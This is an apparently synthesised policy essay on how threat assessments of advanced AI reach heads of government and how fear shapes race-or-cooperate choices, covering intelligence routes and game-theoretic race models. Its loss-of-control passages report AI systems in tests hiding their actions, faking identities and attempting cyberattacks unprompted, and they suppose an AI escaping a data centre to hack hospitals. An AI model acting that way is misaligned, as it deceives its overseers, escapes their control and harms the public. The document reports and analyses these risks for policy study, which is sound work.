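# How threat assessments of advanced AI shape leaders' willingness to cooperate internationally

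## What is a threat assessment, and how does it reach a head of government?

A threat assessment is a considered judgement, written for decision-makers, of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and who or what would cause it. For most of the twentieth century, these assessments dealt with armies, missiles and spies. Since about 2023, intelligence agencies, government testing institutes, scientists and AI companies have also been giving heads of government assessments of advanced AI, some of which warn of catastrophe. Fear of a common disaster might push rival governments towards an agreement, or it might equally persuade each of them to try to develop advanced AI before the others.

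### Capability, intent and likelihood

Defence analysts have long worked with a rule of thumb: threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, whose original version was:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Nobody puts real numbers into Singer's formula, but because it multiplies capability by intent, there is no threat if either is zero. A friendly neighbour with nuclear weapons poses no threat, and neither does a hostile group with no weapons. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended because the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent, while the weapons remained. Singer's word "estimated" refers to what one government believes about another, and a government can get both factors wrong.

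Capability and intent describe an actor, while likelihood describes an event. American analysts have strict rules for expressing likelihood. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, ties each verbal expression to a range of percentages. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, and "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 percent. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of their evidence and reasoning. They can think an event very likely and still have low confidence in that judgement, but they must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The agencies have struggled to keep the two apart. A research brief from the National Intelligence University attributes this to the 2007 version of the rules,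 which left "confidence levels" undefined, so each agency drew the lines in its own way.

On this scale, a ten percent chance of an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely", which a busy reader may well find reassuring. ODNI partly addresses this problem by telling analysts to examine alternative outcomes with particular care when an improbable event could have a very large impact.

Singer's formula also fits some AI risks badly. An AI system that escapes its operators has capability, but no foreign ministry behind it whose intentions a spy could discover or a diplomat could change. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, uses a wider scheme of threat (who acts, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what happens when they do). It applies this scheme to cyberattacks. AI tools speed up the attacker's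 work, from scouting a network to writing the code that breaks into it, so people who already had the intent gain capability. The vulnerability lies in complex digital systems and in staff whom a well-crafted message can fool. The consequences can spread from one network to the next and, in a tense moment, lead a government to misread who attacked it and why. The briefing advises policymakers to ask anyone with a proposal whether they regard the actor as humans, humans working with AI, or an AI system on its own.

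### Rival threats and shared dangers

Who the actor is matters directly for cooperation. A rival threat is the harm one state expects from another state's gain in power. Suppose American officials fear that China's military will use a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time) to find flaws in the software of American power stations faster than engineers can fix them. In this case, the United States would suffer the harm while China gained.

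A shared danger is one that would hurt all sides, whichever of them caused it. For example, if an AI system copied itself out of a company's data centre and began breaking into hospital networks around the world to obtain more computing power, hospitals in Shanghai and Chicago would face the same danger whether the company was Chinese or American.

Most warnings of AI catastrophe concern one of three risks, and they fall unevenly across this line.

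Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. It can be a shared threat, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen that would cross borders and endanger everyone, or an ordinary threat from a rival, such as a hostile state's cyberattack. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) combine the two in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, where they want the US government to evaluate, among other threats, what "the worst people and governments in the world" might do with the most advanced models. This makes sense for defensive planning, but it hides a difference that matters for diplomacy, because Washington could work with Beijing against terrorists but could hardly work with it against China's own cyberattacks.

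Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct, is the clearest case of a shared danger. The evidence for it so far comes mostly from tests and contained incidents, and it has been changing. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public overview of frontier AI in December 2025, the UK government stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The newspaper Eastern Eye has reported on tests in which AI systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid their actions without being told to. Such behaviour is a warning sign, but it falls short of full loss of control because the operators could still stop it.

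The clearest example of a rival threat is a decisive advantage, a lead so large that other states could neither catch up nor defend themselves. Each side can fear that the other will gain one. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2025 collection of specialist comments on Chinese AI policy, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society described a growing sense among China's leaders that the United States means to race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), gain a decisive advantage over China and use it. Zelikow and colleagues, writing for American readers, worry about a "world-changing surprise" from enemies with powerful AI tools.

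### Who writes the assessments

Intelligence agencies have produced threat assessments the longest. Their officers study foreign governments and armed groups and have access to secret sources. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids them to shape a judgement to suit any policy. AI security institutes are government bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute says it tests leading systems before their public release and informs policymakers in the UK and allied countries. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects of two years of testing: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. The institute's American counterpart is part of the Department of Commerce. According to Zelikow and colleagues, a presidential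 memorandum of October 2024 made it a hub for evaluating national security threats, with authority to do classified work.

Scientific panels work only from published research, but scientists from several countries can sign the same report, which makes it harder for a foreign leader to dismiss it as one government's propaganda. The best-known panel on AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report.

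Companies also assess their own models. A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing the model and the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer knows the model better than any outsider does, but also has more money riding on the results. Zelikow and colleagues say that companies "should not grade their own homework", but concede that government agencies may lack the expertise and equipment to do all the grading themselves. The institutes are a compromise because they answer to a government but depend on the companies for access.

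The dangers an assessment emphasizes probably depend on who writes it. Intelligence officers spend much of their time on what foreign governments intend, while an institute's testers look at what a model can do, whoever is using it. A leader briefed mainly by intelligence officers is therefore likely to hear more about rivals, and less about dangers that both sides face, than one briefed mainly by testers.

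### The American routes

The President's Daily Brief summarizes national security intelligence for the president, key cabinet members and advisers. The intelligence community's *What is the PDB?* dates the practice to 1946, when Harry Truman received the first Daily Summary. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now coordinates and delivers the brief, with contributions from the CIA and other agencies.

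A leader who receives an assessment may not read it. Rodney Faraon, a former CIA briefer quoted by the broadcaster WHYY, said that "every president receives their briefing differently", and not all of them sit down with a briefer. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, recounts that Lyndon Johnson wanted the brief cut to one page so he could read it in bed. Under Richard Nixon, the staff of his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, controlled which assessments reached the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)* includes a passage from a 1970 memorandum to Kissinger in which the analyst Andrew Marshall mentioned a widespread suspicion that Nixon never read the CIA's brief.

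A National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement on one question agreed among the US intelligence agencies, takes much longer to produce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, an account from about 2008, describes the procedure. A senior official, a congressional committee chair or a senior military officer can request an Estimate, or the National Intelligence Council, which manages the process, can start one itself. The National Intelligence Council then defines the questions and chooses a drafter. Agencies comment on the draft and meet to settle their differences, CIA officers vet the sources, and a board of senior intelligence officials approves the text before it goes to the president, senior policymakers and Congress. Agencies that disagree can record their dissent in the text or in footnotes, though readers understand the conclusions as an official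 position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*.

This process takes time, and rushing it has led to serious errors. The agencies finished the October 2002 Estimate on Iraq's weapons in under three weeks, as Congress prepared to vote on war. A Senate committee later found that most of its major judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The State Department's intelligence bureau had objected in a footnote that the evidence for a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was too weak. The 2007 Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months. In AI, a new model can make tests from a year earlier obsolete, so an agency that wants to warn a president has to choose between a quick brief with little cross-checking and a careful Estimate that may describe outdated systems.

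### The British and Chinese routes

In Britain a small central staff, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, drafts assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council. It compares analysis to fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment to understanding the whole picture when some pieces are missing. Senior representatives from across government then review and endorse the papers in the Joint Intelligence Committee. An earlier official statement of the committee's role includes early warning of threats to British interests and "to the international community as a whole", which in effect tells it to look for shared dangers. ODNI, by contrast, describes the purpose of its yearly public survey, the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), as protecting the safety, security and freedom of the American people, though a difference between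 mission statements may not mean much. In Britain, AI test results can also reach Downing Street without passing through the committee, because Jade Leung, the technology chief of the AI Security Institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

Chinese leaders rely heavily on *neican*, or internal reports, which journalists, researchers and officials write for the leadership alone. Wang's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* describes how leaders mark these papers almost daily and add written instructions, which can mobilize the whole bureaucracy. Scientists have used similar direct channels to great effect. In March 1986, four of them wrote to the party's Central Committee, urging China to build up its own strength by pursuing strategic high technology. Deng Xiaoping wrote on the letter that the matter called for a swift decision. After about six months of planning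 by more than 200 experts, the leadership approved the 863 Program, a national effort in high-tech research.

It is less certain whether bad news still reaches Xi Jinping through this channel. In 2022 the Associated Press interviewed a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists, who said that frank reporting had become riskier under Xi, even in confidence. Twelve interviews, several of them anonymous, are not enough to establish how much bad news fails to reach him.

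The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, also holds study sessions roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. The sessions in October 2018 and on 25 April 2025 were on AI. According to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote in the DigiChina collection that no Chinese leader had described AI risk in such strong terms before, but that Xi named no particular risk. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialises in older branches of AI. Outsiders therefore do not know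 whether the warning concerned loss of control, political unrest or American chip controls.

People with personal access can bypass all of these routes, as Kissinger did and as the head of an AI company can when meeting a president in private. Such a conversation is quick and vivid, but the rules above don't apply to it. The executive doesn't have to put a percentage on a feared outcome, report that colleagues disagree, or keep evidence separate from commercial interest.

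### What counts as cooperation

Governments use the word "cooperation" for commitments of very different weight. The lightest is dialogue, in which officials explain how they see a risk and neither side gives anything up. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or advance notice of tests, lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Washington and Moscow, for example, kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963. Shared norms go further. Governments declare a rule of conduct, such as that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and mostly trust one another to follow it. Verified limits restrict what each side may build or do and include verification, which is how the parties check that the others are complying. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, for example, allowed each side to send inspectors to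 the other's territory. A leader who is frightened enough to agree to a hotline may still be far from willing to accept inspectors.

It also matters a great deal whom a government cooperates with. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, but China did not sign. Zelikow and colleagues want further cooperation through a coalition of allies that would assess AI threats together and defend against them. Such a coalition would also be part of a contest with China. An assessment can bring allies closer while driving rivals further apart, so the harder test of a warning is whether it persuades adversaries to cooperate.

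### Five steps from warning to agreement

For a warning to end in an agreement between rivals, five things have to happen:

1. The warning reaches the leader.
2. The leader believes it.
3. The leader comes to prefer cooperation.
4. The rival leader does too.
5. The two sides find terms that both can check and keep.

Each step can fail on its own. If Marshall's colleagues were right about Nixon, the daily brief failed at step one. Deng's reply to the four scientists shows that a leader can receive a message, accept it within days and answer with a national programme, without step three ever arising. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of completing all five is then 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. At those odds, even a sound and well-delivered warning would usually produce no agreement.

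Every case below, from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer to AI, goes through these five steps. We cannot tell from the outcome alone whether a leader never heard the warning, heard it and chose to race, or wanted a deal but found no partner.

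## Why would fear lead to cooperation rather than to an arms race?

A leader can fully believe a warning about AI and still conclude that the country should develop it faster, in which case step three fails. Theorists of international politics studied why this happens long before anyone worried about AI, and most of their explanations depend on what the leader fears and what the leader expects from the rival.

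### The security dilemma

Much of what one state does for its own safety makes other states less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to protect its shipping, but a fleet that strong could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany began building a powerful navy, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis thought the British were partly right about the German navy, but that they often overlooked how threatening their own looked to Germany.

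In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, the hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet a hunter who suspects that another will leave has a reason to leave too. States deciding whether to race may be in a similar position, called an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back and racing if it does not. In a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to race is stronger because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint to a race.

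Jervis argued that in either game, states are more likely to cooperate when they have more to gain from it, more to lose from an all-out contest, less to gain by exploiting the other side, and less to lose by being exploited, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Fear can change several of these conditions at once, with opposite effects. Leaders have more reason to hold back if they grow more afraid of what happens when everyone races, but more reason to race if they grow more afraid of holding back alone. Both fears were present when American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents felt that the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters feared a Soviet bomb and wanted to build one faster, arguing that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

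The dilemma eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses both conditions. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so closely integrated that they are often functionally identical. For instance, a program that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can also find them in a rival's. James Fearon is less pessimistic about the balance between attack and defence. He doubts that even very advanced AI would allow a safe first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, since the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or cut its systems off from outside networks.

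A leader also has to consider restraint as an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, then recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

### Allies, gains and emergencies

In the 1980s the political scientist Stephen Walt proposed that states ally against whichever state looks most threatening, even if another is stronger. He judged a threat by a state's overall power, its nearness, its capacity to attack and its apparent intentions. On this theory, known as balance of threat, a leader who becomes more afraid of a rival will arm and draw allies closer. The theory fits Jervis's example of Britain and France, which each felt safer when the other rearmed after Hitler's rise.

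An AI system outside anyone's control might not unite Washington and Beijing in the same way. Walt's theory is about states, and his test of intentions, like Singer's formula, is a poor fit for a runaway program. Also, if the program came from an American data centre, China might well treat the United States as the source of the danger and strengthen its defences against both the program and the United States.

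Another objection to cooperation concerns relative gains. Joseph Grieco and other realists, who see international politics as a contest for security and power, argued that governments care about who gains more from an agreement as well as whether they gain at all, because a partner that gains more could later use the advantage against them. Jervis accepts a version of this argument. He recommends agreements that benefit the other side, but only if the benefits don't leave it better able to threaten you. On this view, the more a government fears a rival, the less attractive even a beneficial agreement becomes. A shared disaster that hurts both sides equally would leave the gap between them unchanged, so leaders who cared only about the gap would have no reason to prevent it.

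Neoliberals, who expect more from international institutions than realists do, think states can often escape such contests. Jervis argues in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that the two schools disagree less about how much conflict there is than about whether states could be secure without it.

The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, studied how an issue becomes a matter of security, a process they called securitisation. Someone with authority presents a danger as a threat to survival, the audience accepts this, and measures that ordinary politics would rule out become acceptable. A frightening warning should therefore give a leader more freedom to act. The theory doesn't predict what the leader will do with that freedom. That depends partly on whose survival seems to be at stake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,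 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites two examples. In 2023 many leading experts appealed to the survival of humanity by signing a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission appealed to the needs of the United States when it called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI).

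### A race in invented numbers

A small example makes it easier to see when fear changes a leader's choice. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. If there is no disaster, each gets a payoff of 3 when both hold back and 1 when both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A disaster can happen only if at least one side races, and it lowers each side's payoff by 20, whoever caused it.

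Suppose both leaders put the chance of disaster at 2 percent if one of them races and 2.5 percent if both do. Racing alone is worth 4 − (0.02 × 20) = 3.6, which beats the 3 from joint restraint. If the rival races, joining in is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while holding back is worth 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better in both cases, so both leaders race and get 0.5 each, although joint restraint would have given each of them 3.

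Now a new assessment raises the estimates to 10 and 12.5 percent, and both leaders believe it. Racing alone falls to 4 − 2 = 2, which is worse than joint restraint. But if the rival races, joining in is worth −1.5 and holding back −2. Each leader now wants to do whatever the other does, so the warning has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If *p* is the probability that the rival will restrain itself, a leader should do the same when

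3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) ≥ 2*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*),

which works out at *p* ≥ 1/3. The leader needs to think there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other side will hold back.

The table gives the expected payoffs to one side, including three variations.

| Chance of disaster with one racer / two | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 2.5% | 3 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | Racing always better |
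| 10% / 12.5% | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 | Depends on trust |
| 10% / 20% | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | Restraint always better |
| 10% / 12.5%, prize of 6 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −1.5 | Racing always better |
| 10% / 20%, prize of 6 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −3 | Do the opposite of the rival |

The more leaders fear disaster, the less they need to trust a rival before restraint becomes their better choice. If a second racer always makes disaster a quarter more likely, trust starts to matter when the chance of disaster with one racer passes 5 percent. At 6 percent, a leader would need to be about 78 percent sure of the rival's restraint, but at 15 percent, a leader would need to be only 11 percent sure. Above 20 percent, restraint is better whatever the rival does. By coincidence, the range from 5 to 20 percent is what American intelligence analysts must call "very unlikely". Leaders who ignored every risk with that label would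 not notice that their best choice had changed.

So far, the example has assumed that both leaders believe the warning. If only one does, the other still sees the payoffs in the first row of the table and races. The convinced leader expects this and races too, because racing yields −1.5 and not racing yields −2, so convincing only one leader doesn't change what either country does.

If a second racer instead raised the risk from 10 to 20 percent, joining a race would be worth 1 − 4 = −3, against −2 for staying out, so the convinced leader would hold back even if the rival did not. Whether a second racer would add that much risk depends on where the danger comes from. If each country's programme carries its own independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, two programmes carry a 19 percent chance. If the danger depends only on how advanced the leading system is, a second programme may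 add little risk beyond the pressure to hurry.

The same assessment may also make the prize look bigger. Suppose it raises the value of racing alone from 4 to 6, with the risks back at 10 and 12.5 percent. Racing alone is now worth 6 − 2 = 4, more than the 3 from joint restraint, and joining a race still beats staying out, so the leaders are back in a prisoner's dilemma, with five times the original danger. This variation probably matters most for AI, because the same capability can be both the danger and the prize. If testers find that a model can break into almost any computer network without human help, a leader learns both that an accident could be terrible and that the model would make a formidable weapon.

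When the prize is larger and the risk is doubled, each side wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. Game theorists call this Chicken. Jervis points out that each player then tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Leaders who do this about AI could frighten each other into a deal, or they could end up racing each other.

Concern for relative gains can also undo the effect of a warning. Suppose that, at 10 and 12.5 percent, a leader subtracts some fraction of the rival's payoff from the country's own. Once that fraction exceeds one fifth, racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does.

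A warning about a powerful technology can push leaders toward cooperation or toward an arms race. It favours restraint only if it raises their estimate of the shared danger more than their estimate of the benefits of winning the race. Unless the danger is extreme, the warning also has to convince the rival.

### What models of AI races add

Governments and companies can choose how carefully to race, as well as whether to race at all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how much care to take. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score for capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival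 succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), *s* is one half, and so is the chance of disaster. Halving the enmity makes both teams completely safe. If there are five teams instead of two, still at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

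More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams can see each other's capabilities. For the two bitter rivals, the formula then gives a two-in-three chance of disaster, because a team with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model already know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are, so the added risk comes from learning who is ahead. Threat assessments can cover both the technology's dangers and a rival's progress, and an agency that reports both in one briefing may cancel the effect of its warning about the dangers.

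Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come to nearly the opposite view of transparency. Their two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm could improve on by changing course alone. (Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on strategies that depend only on the current state of the race.) At medium risk, the firms may either race or pace themselves to match safety research, and at high risk only pacing survives. The boundaries are

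(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α,

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how much the rival's progress lowers them. For *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are hazard rates of 0.5 and 1. A larger α moves both of them up, so the more valuable the technology, the more dangerous it has to be before firms slow down. This agrees with the invented example, as do the three ranges of risk.

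Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Knowing a rival's position is harmful when each side chooses its precautions only once, but helpful when each can keep responding to the other. Governments can usually keep responding, since they can revise their policies from year to year. They would be closer to having only one choice if a single breakthrough could decide the contest. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

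In one worked example, a firm with a small lead slows down until a relentless rival catches up, then starts racing again. It earns 0.3396 times its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing all along. The loss is small, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless would still refuse to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of the contest between firms from the effects of the risk that each racer imposes on everyone else and of discounting, the lower value that firms place on later profits.

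Limited evidence suggests that people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their appetite for risk alone did not explain this. A laboratory game is very different from government decision-making, but the result suggests that telling leaders their country is behind may be a poor way to make them careful.

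### Three ways for a race to go wrong

Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. They argue that a race between the United States and China would create three risks: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI that wins the race.

AI could lead to war in several ways. Faster, more automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some states might let AI systems make decisions about nuclear launches. Because inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, two governments might each expect to win a war. A government that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would happen soon, because superintelligence is still theoretical and both countries have nuclear weapons.

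Not all three risks discourage racing. A leader who fears losing the race may want to go faster. That fear supports restraint only if the rival would otherwise stay out, and Rendall and colleagues think that China, at least in public, is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If they are right, American fear of a race could start one. Loss of control is their most distinctive risk because even the winner would suffer from it. It lowers the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, which has to fall before a prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game.

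Fear is less likely to lead to cooperation when leaders badly want to avoid defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who invoke the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the example with the 10 and 12.5 percent risks, if being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, the leader would need to be 91 percent sure that the rival would hold back, instead of 33 percent.

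The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the danger was a reason to race. A country with a comfortable lead, he wrote, could use part of it to make AI safe and could negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would let the United States build such a lead without attacking, and that Washington would care enough about safety to give some of it up. Their reply is persuasive about the plan's risks, but it doesn't prove that restraint is safer if China is racing.

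In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that competitive haste is already leading companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make countries more secretive.

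### Can a government be treated as one player?

These models treat each country as a single person who weighs costs and benefits. Real governments contain ministries, armed forces and party factions that want different things, and private companies build most frontier AI systems. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. A president's preferences could be quite different from theirs. Some of the people who supply the warnings also have their own interests. Rendall and colleagues write that the technology industry does much of the lobbying for the idea of a race with China, and compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats.

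A partial reply is that the payoffs can include domestic politics, as they did in Jervis's 1978 analysis. He noted that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes weapons attractive for their own sake, and easier when urgent domestic needs make them expensive. In the invented example at 10 percent risk, if the rival shows restraint, a leader gains only 1 point more from restraint than from racing. If lobbies or voters rewarded racing with more than 1 point, the prisoner's dilemma would return.

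The payoffs don't have to be accurate either, because leaders act on the danger they perceive, as Jervis emphasised. Psychology helps explain why that perception can be far from the truth. The models can also allow for an irrational rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust in the other's good sense is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are sensible. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to ruin. With high trust, the chance that two sensible firms race forever becomes very small.

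Adding domestic politics to the payoffs makes the models more realistic but harder to refute. Once a theorist knows what leaders chose, they can always find a lobby or a grudge that makes the payoffs match that choice. Researchers can only test the models properly if they base the payoffs on what leaders said and wrote before choosing.

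## Why do leaders believe some warnings and dismiss others?

Two leaders can read the same intelligence and see very different dangers. In the winter of 1938–39, the British government received reports that Hitler was seriously considering an attack on the West. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, thought them impossible to ignore, but the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, doubted them and preferred the more optimistic account of his ambassador in Berlin.

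### Prior beliefs

The classic explanation, from Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), is that people fit new information to what they already believe. An official who thinks a rival is aggressive will take a threat as proof of aggression and a concession as a trick, while a colleague who thinks the rival is frightened can explain both just as easily. Jervis thought this was often reasonable, because most evidence about other governments is ambiguous, and officials who changed their view whenever a fact didn't fit would never keep a policy for long. But he argued that they usually hold on to their views too long, and that they count evidence as support when it fits other explanations equally well.

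Some of the disagreement arises because leaders can reason correctly about the same warning and still reach different conclusions. Suppose one president starts with a 2 percent estimate of an AI catastrophe and another with 20 percent. Both receive a warning that testers would be four times as likely to write if the danger were real than if it were not. Under Bayes' rule, each should multiply the starting odds by four, which takes the first president to about 7.5 percent and the second to 50 percent. A third president also starts at 20 percent, but assumes that AI companies and the institutes that depend on them would sound the alarm whether or not the danger were real. This president learns nothing from the warning and stays at 20 percent.

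### What leaders notice and what agencies count

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence leaders and intelligence agencies use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the second Reagan administration's views of the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1988. For an earlier article on the same cases, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

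Some theorists argued that governments watch a rival's military strength. Others argued that they watch for actions that a government only pretending to be peaceful would be less likely to take, such as pulling out of a war or signing a binding treaty. Yarhi-Milo proposed a third answer, selective attention. Leaders trust evidence that fits their own theories or that is vivid, especially their impressions of people they have met, while intelligence agencies trust what they are good at measuring. In each case she studied, she checked whether judgements changed when the rival's forces or behaviour did, and then looked at the reasons people gave.

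Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, interpreted the same Soviet interventions in Africa differently. Brzezinski, who had distrusted Moscow more from the start, concluded that they were part of a grand design, while Vance thought the Soviets were taking opportunities as they arose. Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and come away believing that they understood each other, but now he took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence and decided that the Soviets could not be trusted. Vance saw the invasion as an aberration. Soviet forces were growing throughout this period, but none of the three men gave that as a reason for his view of Soviet intentions.

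Reagan changed his mind in the opposite direction. He cited Soviet actions, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and his impressions of Mikhail Gorbachev from four summits, and he came to see Gorbachev almost as a friend. By mid-1988 he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had a fundamentally different view of Soviet aims. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary for much of that time, had met Gorbachev less often and never changed his view. The intelligence agencies did not revise theirs until mid-1989.

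The agencies instead used their expertise in Soviet forces to judge Soviet intentions. Analysts had built up that expertise because missiles and divisions can be counted and tracked for years. Yarhi-Milo quotes George Tenet, a former CIA director, as saying that intelligence was "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them." American agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also tended to think Soviet aims were more aggressive. Yarhi-Milo points out that inferring intentions from forces could be circular, because analysts relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then used the projections to infer Soviet intentions.

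In the two Cold War cases, she found no sign that American leaders used National Intelligence Estimates to judge Soviet intentions. The agencies sometimes deferred to the leaders. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled that he had never met Brezhnev and had to admit that the president might understand Brezhnev better than he did.

Personal impressions can be badly wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." Yarhi-Milo studied what such judgements were based on, not whether they were correct. Her evidence is also limited to three cases, all involving Western democracies judging undemocratic rivals. She chose leaders who had met their opponents, which may make personal impressions look more important than they usually are.

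### A danger without an adversary

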